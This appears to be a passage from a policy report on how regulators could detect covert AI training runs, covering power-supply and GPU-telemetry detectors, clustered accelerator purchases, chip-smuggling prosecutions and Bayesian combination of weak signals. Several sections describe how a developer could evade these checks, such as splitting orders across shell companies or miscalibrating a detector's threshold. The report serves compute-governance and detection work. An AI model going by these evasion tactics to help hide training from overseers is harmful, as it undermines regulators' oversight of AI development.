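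The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, when the chip changes the model's parameters after computing the gradient, which doesn't happen in inference. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip draws less power than during the arithmetic before it. Most of the useful information lay below 20,000 Hz, and the classifier worked almost as well on recordings with 256 times fewer readings. Those recordings still had about 39,000 readings a second, far more than the meter in the facility study took.

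*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, by Rahman and Tajdari, uses data from the chips' own sensors. It samples nine counters once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Across 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia graphics processors, its classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 32. One reading a second is enough here, though not at the site's supply, probably because the other eight counters add information that power readings lack.

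The results were less reliable on unfamiliar hardware. A classifier trained on one type of data-centre chip was right more than 90% of the time on another, but one trained on a consumer card was often right less than half the time on data-centre chips, which matters if the equipment is in a house. Rahman and Tajdari also checked a desktop computer's power readings against an ordinary smart plug for 49 workloads. The counters are useful to a regulator only if the owner cannot tamper with them, which would require protected hardware.

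A detector can also be trained on only one kind of work and then measure how much other work differs from it. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tests this approach on a single chip. Its detector learned only from training runs of Llama models, but it also recognised training runs of Qwen, a different family of language models. Inference and the training of an image classifier differed more from the Llama runs. BERT, an older language model, was close to the detector's boundary, so how well the method recognises related kinds of training may depend on how similar they are to the Llama runs.

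*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reversed this approach by fitting a detector only to the work an operator had declared, in this case inference and idle time. Using 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods that contained training. As a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 training episodes, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If a monitor on each of 320 chips performed equally well, the site would produce about 36 false alarms an hour.

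Kimpson's method also depends on a complete recording of the declared work. When he left idle time out of the recording, the alarm was on during 99.97% of idle periods, which a regulator would notice. But when he left it out of only the data used to fit the detector and kept it in the data used to set the threshold, the detector missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work. A regulator can catch this second error by running some known training and checking that the alarm sounds.

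| Place of measurement | Readings per second | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site's electricity supply | 20 | Simulated data centre | 96–100% hit rate at 1% false alarms |
| Chip's own sensors | 1 | Nine models of graphics processor | 98.9% hit rate at 3.1% false alarms |
| Chip's power cable | 10 million | One H200 | 97% accuracy across three classes |
| Chip's power cable, declared work only | 200,000 | One H200 | At least 99.9% of training periods flagged |

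The percentages in the table come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. Probing a chip's cable or reading its sensors requires someone to enter the building or control the hardware, and by then the regulator has found the site. Only the meter on the electricity supply could provide evidence before an inspection.

### The missing field data and other rhythmic loads

The facility study's main weakness is its lack of real recordings. Ko and Zhu could not test their model against facility measurements because none were public, and Kimpson and colleagues created the inference part themselves. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also notes the lack of real-world data. The rhythm is well established, since operators have had to manage it, but no one has tested the 96% hit rate in a real building with lifts, pumps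 and air conditioning.

The assumption that inference has no rhythm is particularly doubtful. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the power use of real chips every tenth of a second during fine-tuning and inference. When a server handled a fixed number of requests at once, each group of requests started together and finished at similar times before the next group started, so the server's power rose and fell with each group. Requests from real users arrive less evenly, but a company that processes a large batch of documents overnight could produce this pattern.

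In simulation, Kimpson and colleagues gave three classifiers five other rhythmic loads that produced no trained model, including periodic inference requests, a power controller that switched up and down, and a non-AI program with a cycle similar to that of training. All three classifiers labelled at least 97% of the recordings of each load as training, so the likelihood ratio against loads like these is close to 1. The researchers also measured such a controller rhythm on a single physical Nvidia A100. It appeared whenever the chip's load varied, at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz, which is inside the band that the detector searches.

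In houses, the site-level detector would have to distinguish training from appliances such as induction hobs, some of which switch on and off every few seconds at low settings. None of these studies tested it against household appliances. Fast readings might help more with cryptocurrency mining, the non-AI load that is hardest to distinguish from training with interval meters. Mining machines work independently and do not stop together to exchange gradients, so their combined power should be almost steady. Rahman and Tajdari included 36 mining runs among their non-AI workloads, but nobody seems to have compared mining with training using a meter on a building's supply.

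Even a correct detection does not establish how large the training run is. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power alone puts only a weak bound on the amount of hidden computation, because the energy needed for one operation varies so much. A regulator could learn that a site is probably training a model without learning whether the run exceeds a legal threshold.

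### Runs split between homes

In a low-communication run over home connections, nothing synchronises the houses' faster power rhythms between exchanges. If one house has a cadence of 1.00 Hz and another 1.03 Hz, they drift a full cycle apart in 33 seconds. A meter that measured many houses together, for example at a substation, would record a blurred rhythm. The combined swing of 40 unsynchronised houses would typically be only about six times that of one house (the square root of 40), compared with 40 times if they were synchronised.

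Within each house, the chips in a server still synchronise after every step, so a meter on that house's supply could record a regular cycle in power use. The cycle would probably be weaker than in a large cluster, because chips in the same server exchange data very quickly and hardly have to pause. The single A100 had no other chip to wait for, and its power varied by only a few watts around 370. Wang and colleagues did find clear cycles in servers with four chips, including deeper drops when the program paused to save the model. However, their readings came from sensors on the chips, and they have not yet measured whole servers or buildings.

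The steps in the published low-communication runs were also slower than the detector's range, which starts at 0.3 Hz, or one cycle every 3.3 seconds. INTELLECT-1 took about 23 seconds per local step and Covenant-72B about 40. The problem also occurs outside homes. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measured power swings with cycles of up to tens of seconds.

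A regulator could extend the search to slower rhythms by using longer frames. At INTELLECT-1's pace, each frame would have to last about six minutes to hold as many cycles as a frame does at 1 Hz. The whole recording would take just under two hours, which is short compared with a 42-day run. More household appliances cycle at this pace than at 1 Hz, such as ovens that switch heating elements on and off to hold a temperature, but few of them cycle day and night for weeks.

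## Clustered purchases of accelerators

Purchase records can point to a covert run before anyone switches on a machine, and the sums are large enough to notice. Rahman prices an H100 at $25,000, then multiplies by 1.64 to cover the server around it and by 1.23 for the equipment that joins servers into a cluster. For the 320 chips of a 90-day run at 10^24 FLOP:

320 × $25,000 × 1.64 × 1.23 ≈ $16 million

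Forty servers with eight chips each cost about $13.2 million before networking, at about $330,000 a server. A developer willing to wait can spend much less. Rahman's cheapest configuration for the same run costs $1.6 million and uses 32 H100s for about two years, with faster 8-bit arithmetic.

### From the chip maker to the buyer

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need. Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration makes it feasible to track every new chip from the factory.

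Nvidia sells most of its accelerators to companies that build servers, such as Supermicro and Dell. These companies may sell directly to large cloud companies, while smaller customers usually buy from a distributor or reseller. Each sale leaves a record, but different companies hold the records.

| Step | What the records contain | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| Factory to chip maker | Production counts, serial numbers | TSMC, Nvidia |
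| Chip maker to server builder | Invoice, serial numbers | Nvidia, the server builder |
| Server builder to distributor or reseller | Invoice, delivery address, which chips are in which server | Both companies |
| Reseller to buyer | Invoice, delivery address, payment | The reseller, the buyer, their banks |
| Crossing a border | Declared goods, value, sender and recipient | Customs offices, freight companies |
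| After delivery | Warranty claims, support requests | The server builder, sometimes Nvidia |

No one sees the whole chain of sales. Epoch AI explains that chip companies count a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which can be a server builder rather than the company that will use the chips. Nvidia's accounts can therefore be complete without showing where a server ended up. The reseller knows the buyer's name and address, but not what the same buyer ordered from a competitor.

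Governments already hold customs records, and comparing two countries' records of the same trade can reveal hidden shipments. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. That gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. It doesn't identify the buyers, and customs records don't cover chips that stay in one country.

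### What the ownership data can show

There is no public register of who owns which chip. The closest substitute is Epoch AI's database, in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips have a known owner. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the remaining 4.5 million consist of 1.12 million attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million with other owners, some smaller known companies and some unknown. Epoch AI updated its sales database in November 2026, but there seems to be no newer count of traced chips.

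These figures come from estimates of market share, so "traced" does not mean that anyone followed individual chips. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, press reports and the customers' own capital spending. It attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, for example.

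Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* cannot reveal a few hundred missing chips, because the top of most of its ranges is about twice the bottom. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error that had inflated the holdings of "Other" owners by around 1 million H100-equivalents, about 5% of the estimated world total. That is more than 3,000 times the hardware for a 10^24 FLOP training run. The database, which Epoch AI built to study who controls computing power, also does not record where the chips are.

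The data is more useful for deciding where to look. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so a regulator could get an inventory of most of the stock from these five companies.

The other 29% is harder because it includes dozens of specialised AI cloud companies (neoclouds), as well as government-backed projects, national laboratories and businesses that prefer to own their machines. This group is also likely to grow in absolute terms. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

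### Linking orders that belong together

Suppose a law required sellers to report every accelerator sale, and a regulator wanted to know about anyone who acquired more than 16 H100s. A developer who knew the limit could avoid notice by ordering one server at a time under several company names. To detect this, a program has to identify which orders come from the same buyer. The following orders are invented.

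| Date | Buyer | Delivery address | Paying account | Director | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Company A | Unit 4 | 101 | Ms P | 8 |
| 9 March | Company B | Unit 9 | 101 | Mr Q | 8 |
| 20 March | Company C | Unit 12 | 202 | Mr Q | 8 |
| 2 April | Company D | Unit 12 | 303 | Ms R | 8 |
| 4 April | Company E | Unit 20 | 404 | Mr S | 8 |

Companies A and B paid from the same account, B and C have the same director, and C and D used the same address. These links put all four in one group, even though A and D have nothing directly in common. Company E stays outside the group. The program then adds up the chips the group bought over a moving window, such as the previous 60 days. On 2 April the total reaches 32, twice the limit, although no company bought more than eight.

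A chain of shared details can also link unrelated buyers. Thousands of small companies may share the address of the agent who registered them, and many buyers may send deliveries to one freight warehouse. The program therefore has to give little weight to any address, account or director that appears on a large number of orders.

The length of the window matters as much as the links. A developer who spreads 40 servers evenly over two years buys one about every 18 days. A 30-day window contains at most two of them, or 16 chips, which does not exceed the limit. A 12-month window contains about 20, or 160 chips, but a longer window also includes more ordinary purchases by growing companies. Waiting also puts the developer at a disadvantage, because the first servers either sit idle or are used to start a run with only a fraction of the planned hardware.

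A limit based only on computing speed can create another loophole. Under the MIRI draft's original limit, a site could hold 50 older A100 chips without registering, because their combined speed is slightly below that of 16 H100s. But the A100s would have 4,000 GB of high-bandwidth memory, about three times as much as the H100s, so they could train a larger model. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore adds a memory limit of 1,280 GB.

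MIRI expects the change to nearly double an evader's costs and multiply the number of sites by five. Rahman's later paper estimates the added cost at roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Either way, more sites mean more orders, deliveries and rental contracts that could reveal a link. A purchase-reporting rule would need the same change, or buyers would order the older chips.

### Counting orders by area

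A careful developer may leave no shared account or director. The regulator can still count large orders in each area and ask whether a cluster is more than chance would produce. If orders arrive independently, at an average of λ a month, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of each count. For an average of 0.2 large orders per postcode per month:

P(4 or more) = 1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2²/2 + 0.2³/6) ≈ 0.00006

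For any one postcode, four orders in a month would be a remarkable coincidence. In a country with 30,000 postcodes it is routine:

30,000 × 0.000057 ≈ 1.7 clusters a month

Even if nobody was training in secret, about 20 postcodes a year would reach four orders by chance. A regulator who looked at only one of them might wrongly put the odds against innocence at 17,000 to 1, overlooking that the program picked it out of 30,000 postcodes because it had a cluster.

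A moving window makes coincidences more common, because four orders can fall within a month of each other without falling in the same calendar month. At the same average, nearly seven orders a month would complete a group of four within the preceding month. Raising the threshold to five orders would reduce the calendar-month figure from 1.7 clusters to about 0.07, but the regulator would miss a developer who placed only four.

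The larger problem is that some postcodes normally receive far more large orders than others. Suppose that 300 of the 30,000 postcodes contain a technology park or a university and average four large orders a month, while the others average 0.16. The national average is still 0.2, but each busy postcode has a 57% chance of reaching four orders in a given month. The program would therefore flag about 170 of them every month, a hundred times as many as in the simple calculation.

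The regulator can fix this by using each postcode's own average. A busy postcode would then need about 15 orders in a month to be as surprising as four in a quiet one, so a developer could easily hide purchases there. If a postcode averages four orders a month, four extra would bring the total to eight, and eight or more occur by chance about once every 20 months. Counting by area is therefore most likely to catch someone who has servers delivered to a residential street.

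### Reporting rules in other trades

No jurisdiction seems to require sellers to report bulk domestic purchases of accelerators. American law has long required similar reports for cash, handguns and addictive medicines, and each rule treats split purchases differently.

Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and they must add up smaller amounts if they know the same person is behind them. Splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime, even if the money is legal. Banks must also report transactions they find suspicious, without telling the customer. A similar law could make it an offence for a developer to split an order for servers to avoid a report, and prosecutors would not have to prove that any training took place.

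A licensed dealer must report anyone who buys two or more handguns within five consecutive business days. The rule requires no judgement, so dealers have little excuse for failing to report. But each dealer can count only its own sales, so someone who buys one handgun from each of two dealers triggers no report. This is a reason to record every accelerator sale in a central database and total each buyer's purchases across sellers.

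Distributors of controlled drugs have the broadest duty. They must design a system to detect suspicious orders, including those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart from a customer's normal pattern. This duty comes closest to the cluster test because the seller compares each order with what it expects from that customer.

Evidence on what these reports achieve is patchy. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 American banks in 2018 and found that law enforcement followed up a median of about 4% of their suspicious-activity reports. That figure understates the reports' value, because investigators also search old reports when they already have a suspect. The criminologist Christopher Koper studied handgun sales in Maryland and estimated that guns from multiple purchases were up to 64% more likely than others to turn up in crime or trafficking. This difference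 is real but small for a signal that has to be used on its own.

The drug rule, which requires sellers to report suspicious orders, failed most visibly. Over two years, wholesalers shipped almost 9 million opioid pills to a single pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. That excess was obvious without a statistical test. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found that only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors were reporting suspicious orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration's central database, while others sent reports to local offices. The sellers knew about the orders but made money by filling them. Chip resellers, whose servers sell for $330,000 each, would have the same incentive to ignore suspicious orders.

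### Records in the chip-smuggling cases

The only substantial evidence on hidden accelerator purchases comes from chip smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Many of the smuggling prosecutions have not reached a verdict, so some of what follows is alleged rather than proven.

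According to the indictment in the largest case, the buyer ordered more servers than it could store or use. The Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. The indictment accuses people at Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion of servers to the buyer, a pass-through company, which then sent most of them to China through brokers. It alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025 alone. Epoch AI notes that the Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the company long before the charges became public.

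In August 2025, prosecutors charged the two operators of ALX Solutions, a small California company, and payments to the company were part of the evidence. It had declared customers in Singapore and elsewhere, but according to the complaint, the money came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China. An American export officer who tried to check on one large order could not find the supposed customer at its Singapore address. Epoch AI estimates that the case involved about 1,600 chips.

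The third case, from November 2025, is closer in size to a covert training run. Prosecutors allege that a group used a Florida company named Janford Realtor to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Epoch AI counts 400 A100s, equivalent to 126 H100s. Prosecutors say that the company never did any real-estate business and that the scheme received almost $4 million by wire from China. An order of 400 chips would be normal for a cloud company, but a real-estate company has no obvious use for them.

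These records describe how prosecutors built their cases, but not always what first drew attention to a scheme, which may have been an informant, a rival seller or a routine check. It is therefore impossible to say how many of the schemes a cluster detector would have found by itself.

Comparing a company's imports with its inventory can provide a similar clue without a prosecution. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's own check of its sites had found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The difference of about 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none of those processors went to China.

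An order's size alone can trigger a check. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order so large that Nvidia required its own staff to inspect the installation. Epoch AI counted 2,400 chips in the order, more than seven times what a 10^24 run needs. Smaller orders are common in this trade. One vendor in China told the New York Times that companies bought 200 or 300 chips from him at a time.

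### How well purchase records might work

Rahman dismisses monitoring internet traffic but calls financial and procurement intelligence "very well-suited" to uncovering distributed training. He argues that evaders need hardware worth millions or billions of dollars and that private buyers in market economies cannot easily hide spending on that scale. He compares splitting orders to structuring bank deposits, which investigators already detect, and suggests auditing organisations suspected of undisclosed purchases.

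The argument is strongest for large runs. Rahman estimates that a developer using only small unregistered sites would need $441 million of hardware to match Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and $3.8 billion to reach 10^26 FLOP. His minimum for 10^24 FLOP is $1.6 million, which many medium-sized companies could spend on computers without attracting attention. His table of countermeasures gives no effectiveness rating for procurement intelligence, although it rates six other countermeasures.

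Other proposals focus more on tracking chips than on tracking money. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations and two include financial intelligence.

The smuggling cases give a rough idea of how much is detected. Epoch AI assumes, without having measured it, that authorities and journalists have found about 25% of smuggled computing power. It based this figure partly on research into tax evasion, where the detection rate is around 25%, and corporate fraud, where it is 33%. Its uncertainty range is 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note.

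The detection rate could well be lower for covert training than for smuggling. Smugglers have to cross a border, lie on export forms and usually take money from abroad, and each step creates a record that somebody can check. A developer who buys servers for a hidden site in the same country may break no law until training starts. The purchase involves no false destination to discover, and the seller has no reason to refuse the order.

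### Warning signs and tracking laws

The US Commerce Department publishes a list of red flags for exporters, several of which would also apply to a covert buyer. They include a customer who has little business history, offers cash for an expensive item that people normally finance, or declines the usual installation and maintenance. Another is an order that does not suit the buyer's business, and the department gives the example of a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers.

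In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security added guidance on advanced AI chips. It advised sellers to look more closely at foreign customers founded after October 2022, when the main restrictions began, and at data centres that cannot show they have enough power and cooling for the chips they are buying. Asking about power is useful because an honest buyer can answer easily. The founding date is a poor guide, since many legitimate AI cloud companies are just as new.

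This guidance covers exports, so it would not apply to a domestic sale to the same customer. The bills now before Congress also focus on exports. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a mechanism that tracks their location or monitors inventories. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would also make chip makers share credible information about diversion. By November the bill was part of the Senate's annual defence legislation, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

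Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed agreed in early December to include it in the final package. Both chambers still have to pass the package, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so the act is likely to become law.

Nvidia has announced that AI cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, although an industry group it belongs to had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. According to Eastland, the software can track where processors are for US government audits. Such location records would be much stronger evidence than a purchase pattern, but only for chips that have the tracking mechanism and report their location accurately.

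The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay informants between 10% and 30% of the fines when their original information leads to a successful case, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The Commerce Department would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and employers could not fire people for coming forward. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026. The House does not appear to have voted on it by early December, and the bill lapses in January if Congress takes no further action.

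The programme covers illegal exports, although Rahman would like a parallel one for unauthorised training. An informant could explain what the buyer intends to do with the chips, which a sales record does not show.

### Innocent buyers in bulk

Small cloud companies would cause the false alarms that are hardest to rule out. A new company may have three employees, borrowed money and a rented room, and still order several hundred accelerators within a few weeks. It may also set up a separate company for each site because its lenders want one. This resembles a group of shell companies. But a cloud company wants customers, so it should have a website, contracts and revenue soon after the machines arrive. A covert developer could imitate that by renting out some of its hardware.

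Resellers routinely buy in clusters, so their purchases would dominate any count that did not also track their sales. The regulator would have to subtract each reseller's documented sales from its purchases and examine the difference. If the difference is 40 servers after a year, the reseller might have overestimated demand and still have them, or might have sold them without a record.

Universities' bulk purchases are easier to recognise and predict because they often buy through public tenders, have equipment delivered to known buildings and place many orders near the end of a budget year. However, a single research group could use an approved order for a purpose the university did not know about. Render farms, which produce images for films and advertising, may also expand suddenly when they win a contract. They mostly use graphics cards without high-bandwidth memory, so they would stay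 below the memory limit in MIRI's revised draft.

Excluding known organisations reduces the number of alarms but does not give a false-alarm rate. Measuring that rate would require a complete list of accelerator orders in one country, including small ones, and information about what the buyers did with them. No one appears to have published such a list. Without this data, a regulator can calculate how often clusters would arise by chance under a simple model, but not how often lawful businesses actually produce them.

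### Purchases missing from the records

Second-hand sales make the original buyer a less reliable guide to who owns the chips now. When a cloud company replaces its machines, it may sell hundreds at once to a dealer, who resells them in smaller lots. The manufacturer is not involved in these sales. Rahman lists the A100 at $7,000 a chip, compared with $25,000 for an H100, and finds that the A100 is often the best choice for an evader because it is cheap and plentiful and has a lot of memory. Epoch AI's sales figures do not record when chips leave service, so they cannot be used to tell how many are on the used market.

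Reporting would also miss chips sold before it began. MIRI proposes to locate a very large percentage of existing chips when an agreement takes effect. Even if inspectors found 99% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, about 200,000 would remain, enough for roughly 600 hidden runs of 10^24 FLOP if they were as fast as H100s on average. A developer could also combine old and new hardware. One that already had 300 unregistered chips would need only 20 more for such a run, and only those 20 would appear in the new records.

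Graphics cards fall outside most of these systems, including Epoch AI's count, which covers only dedicated accelerators. Based on the earlier speed comparison, replacing 320 H100s would take about 1,900 RTX 4090 cards. At roughly $2,000 each, the cards would cost just under $4 million, not including the computers to run them. Shops sell these cards to gamers one at a time, so a rule covering every sale would mostly record gamers. A rule for bulk orders, modelled on the one for handguns, would be more practical. But a buyer could split the purchase into 240 orders of eight cards from different shops, and each order would look like a small computer builder restocking.

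## How two weak signals combine

Network traffic, electricity use and bulk purchases each give a regulator far more false alarms than correct ones when used alone. An address with two of these signs is more suspicious than an address with one, but how much more depends mainly on whether the same innocent activity tends to cause both.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, and it is simplest with odds. For two signals, A and B:

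posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂

LR₁ = P(A | covert) ÷ P(A | innocent)

LR₂ = P(B | covert, A) ÷ P(B | innocent, A)

The prior odds come from the base rate, and the posterior odds are the odds after counting both signals. The vertical bar means "given", so P(A | covert) is signal A's hit rate and P(A | innocent) is its false-alarm rate. Odds of x to 1 correspond to a probability of x ÷ (1 + x).

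People get LR₂ wrong. Its two rates apply only to addresses that already show signal A, and they can differ greatly from B's rates in the whole population. The two sets of rates are equal only if the signals are conditionally independent, meaning that among both innocent and covert addresses, those with A are just as likely to have B as those without A.

A musty smell would fail this test in the flats with damp ceilings. Condensation causes both the patch and the smell, so a plumber who has already seen the patch learns little from the smell, however rare musty flats are across the city.

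### A million households

All rates in this example are assumed. Out of 1,000,000 households, 10 train covertly. A step in power use appears in 90% of those 10 and in 0.2% of the rest. A purchase cluster appears in 60% of the covert households and in 0.05% of the rest.

| Signal | Covert households flagged | Innocent households flagged | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a flagged household is covert |
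|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power step | 9 | 2,000 | 450 | 0.4% |
| Purchase cluster | 6 | 500 | 1,200 | 1.2% |

If the two signals are conditionally independent, the likelihood ratios simply multiply:

(10 ÷ 999,990) × 450 × 1,200 = 5.4

Odds of 5.4 to 1 equal a probability of 84%. Counting households gives the same answer. On average, 5.4 of the 10 covert households show both signals (10 × 0.9 × 0.6), and so does about 1 of the 999,990 innocent households (999,990 × 0.002 × 0.0005).

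This result is impressive for two signals that are each wrong about 99 times out of 100. It is very unlikely to hold, because people who buy accelerators in bulk usually run them, which raises their electricity use, so the two signals are not independent.

### When innocent causes overlap

The 500 innocent bulk buyers might include cryptocurrency miners, people who rent out computing power, researchers and small resellers. If half of them run the hardware at home, 250 innocent households show both signals instead of 1, and the probability falls to 5.4 ÷ 255.4, or 2%.

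In the formula, only LR₂ changes. Among covert households with a purchase cluster, 90% show a power step, and among innocent ones 50% do:

LR₂ = 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8

(10 ÷ 999,990) × 1,200 × 1.8 = 0.0216

A power step has a likelihood ratio of 450 by itself but only 1.8 once the regulator knows about the purchase. The combined ratio is 2,160 whichever signal the regulator considers first. If the power step comes first, the purchase multiplies its ratio of 450 by 0.6 ÷ 0.125 = 4.8, since 250 of the 2,000 innocent households with a step are bulk buyers.

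The result is very sensitive to this overlap.

| Share of innocent bulk buyers with a power step | Innocent households with both signals | Probability that a household with both is covert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (independent) | 1 | 84% |
| 1% | 5 | 52% |
| 5% | 25 | 18% |
| 10% | 50 | 10% |
| 50% | 250 | 2% |

Correlation, the usual measure of such an overlap, would not look alarming. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for unrelated signals. Across all the innocent households in the example, the correlation between power steps and purchase clusters is only about 0.25 when half of the bulk buyers have a step. When only 1% of them do, it is 0.004, which most analysts would round to zero, but the probability has already dropped from 84% to 52%.

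Dependence between the two signals matters much less among the covert households. With hit rates of 90% and 60%, an average of between 5 and 6 of the 10 will show both signals however the signals are related, whereas the number of innocent households showing both could be anywhere from 0 to 500.

A regulator combining two weak signals would need to check whether their errors are independent, as researchers have done for detectors of AI-written text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) combines the verdicts of several detectors, assuming they are conditionally independent given whether a page is AI-written. On 1.77 million pages where any alarm had to be false, two of the detectors both flagged 5,278 pages, compared with 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. But their misses on AI-written text were correlated, with a coefficient of up to 0.27.

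A third detector, from the same developer as one of the others, failed the independence check on AI-written text, so treating it as independent would have counted the same evidence twice. A regulator would make the same mistake by counting a thermal image of a house and its electricity meter readings as separate evidence, because nearly all the electricity a server uses leaves the house as heat. The police who raided a Bitcoin mine in the West Midlands had several clues, but the wiring, the ducts and the heat all came from one large electrical load.

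### A weaker signal can make a better pair

Suppose the regulator also has traffic records. The training pattern appears on the lines of 30% of covert households and 2% of innocent ones, and the 2% rate also holds among innocent bulk buyers. This signal is poor by itself, with a likelihood ratio of 15, and it flags 3 covert households along with 20,000 innocent ones.

However, the traffic pattern is a better signal than the power step when combined with purchases. Of the 6 covert households with a purchase cluster, 1.8 also show the traffic pattern, as do 10 of the 500 innocent bulk buyers. A household with both signals therefore has a 15% probability of being covert, compared with 2% for one with a purchase cluster and a power step.

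Traffic adds more evidence to a purchase than the power step does because traffic and purchases have different innocent causes. A miner with a garage full of machines draws a lot of power but sends very little data, and a household that uploads security-camera footage has no reason to buy accelerators. After a purchase, traffic keeps its full likelihood ratio of 15, while the power step loses almost all of its 450. In this example, the power step would add more evidence than traffic only if fewer than 6% of innocent bulk buyers had a power step, because 0.9 ÷ 0.06 is 15.

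The 2% may be too low for bulk buyers. Someone who joins an open training project such as Covenant-72B from home needs the hardware, uses the power and produces the traffic. If 10% of the innocent bulk buyers took part in lawful projects like these, purchases and traffic together would flag 50 of them, and the probability would drop to about 3%.

### The price in missed cases

Each extra signal a regulator requires removes innocent households from the list, but also removes covert ones. The next table assumes that half of the innocent bulk buyers have a power step and that traffic is independent of the other two signals.

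| Signals required | Covert households found | Covert households missed | Innocent households flagged | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 9 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.4% |
| Purchases | 6 | 4 | 500 | 1.2% |
| Traffic | 3 | 7 | 20,000 | 0.01% |
| Power and purchases | 5.4 | 4.6 | 250 | 2% |
| Power and traffic | 2.7 | 7.3 | 40 | 6% |
| Purchases and traffic | 1.8 | 8.2 | 10 | 15% |
| All three | 1.6 | 8.4 | 5 | 24% |

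Requiring all three signals gives the highest probability, about 24%, but misses more than 8 of the 10 covert households. The 24% figure also assumes that the traffic pattern is no more common among bulk buyers who run their hardware at home than among those who don't. If all 10 innocent households with a purchase cluster and the traffic pattern also had a power step, requiring the step would remove none of them. It would remove a tenth of the covert households that have the other two signals, and the probability would fall from 15% to 14%.

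The 10 covert households probably belong to one or two training runs, and a single organisation may have bought all the hardware. The regulator may find a purchase cluster at all 10 addresses if that organisation was careless, but will find none if it bought carefully. An average hit rate of 60% could therefore mean a 60% chance of finding nearly all the households and a 40% chance of finding none.

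### Counting the signals that are absent

A regulator who has checked for a signal and not found it has learned something too. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a paper on students who copy answers from AI assistants, gives a formula that covers both cases. It adds logarithms, which is the same as multiplying likelihood ratios:

L = Σ [Y × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − Y) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))]

Y is 1 if an indicator is present and 0 if it is absent, and p and q are its hit rate and false-alarm rate. The paper assumes that the indicators are conditionally independent. It uses a low estimate for p and a high one for q, so that uncertainty about the rates weakens the case for guilt. If a regulator knew only that the power step's hit rate was at least 70% and its false-alarm rate at most 0.5%, this method would give a step a likelihood ratio of 140 instead of 450.

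In the household example, the 15% probability of covert training given bulk purchases and suspicious traffic includes addresses whose meter readings the regulator hasn't yet seen. Once it has the readings, the probability is 24% for households with a power step and 3% for those without one, of which 0.18 on average are covert and 5 are innocent. A flat meter record would therefore clear many of the bulk buyers with suspicious traffic, unless they have their own generator or keep the machines somewhere else.

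### Matching an address, a line and a buyer

So far the example has assumed that the regulator knows which signals belong together. In practice, the three records are linked to different things. A meter reading is linked to an address and whoever pays the electricity bill. A flow record is linked to a subscriber's line, which the internet provider identifies by a network address that may change. A purchase is linked to a buyer, often a company, whose registered office may be far from where the server ends up.

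Joining such records is called record linkage. One way it can fail is by missing a link, which splits one case into separate, weaker ones. A covert developer can cause this by ordering through a company in another city, renting a house in an employee's name and using the landlord's internet connection. If each of the two links needed to join three records succeeded 80% of the time, the regulator would join all three 64% of the time and find about 1 of the 10 covert households instead of 1.6.

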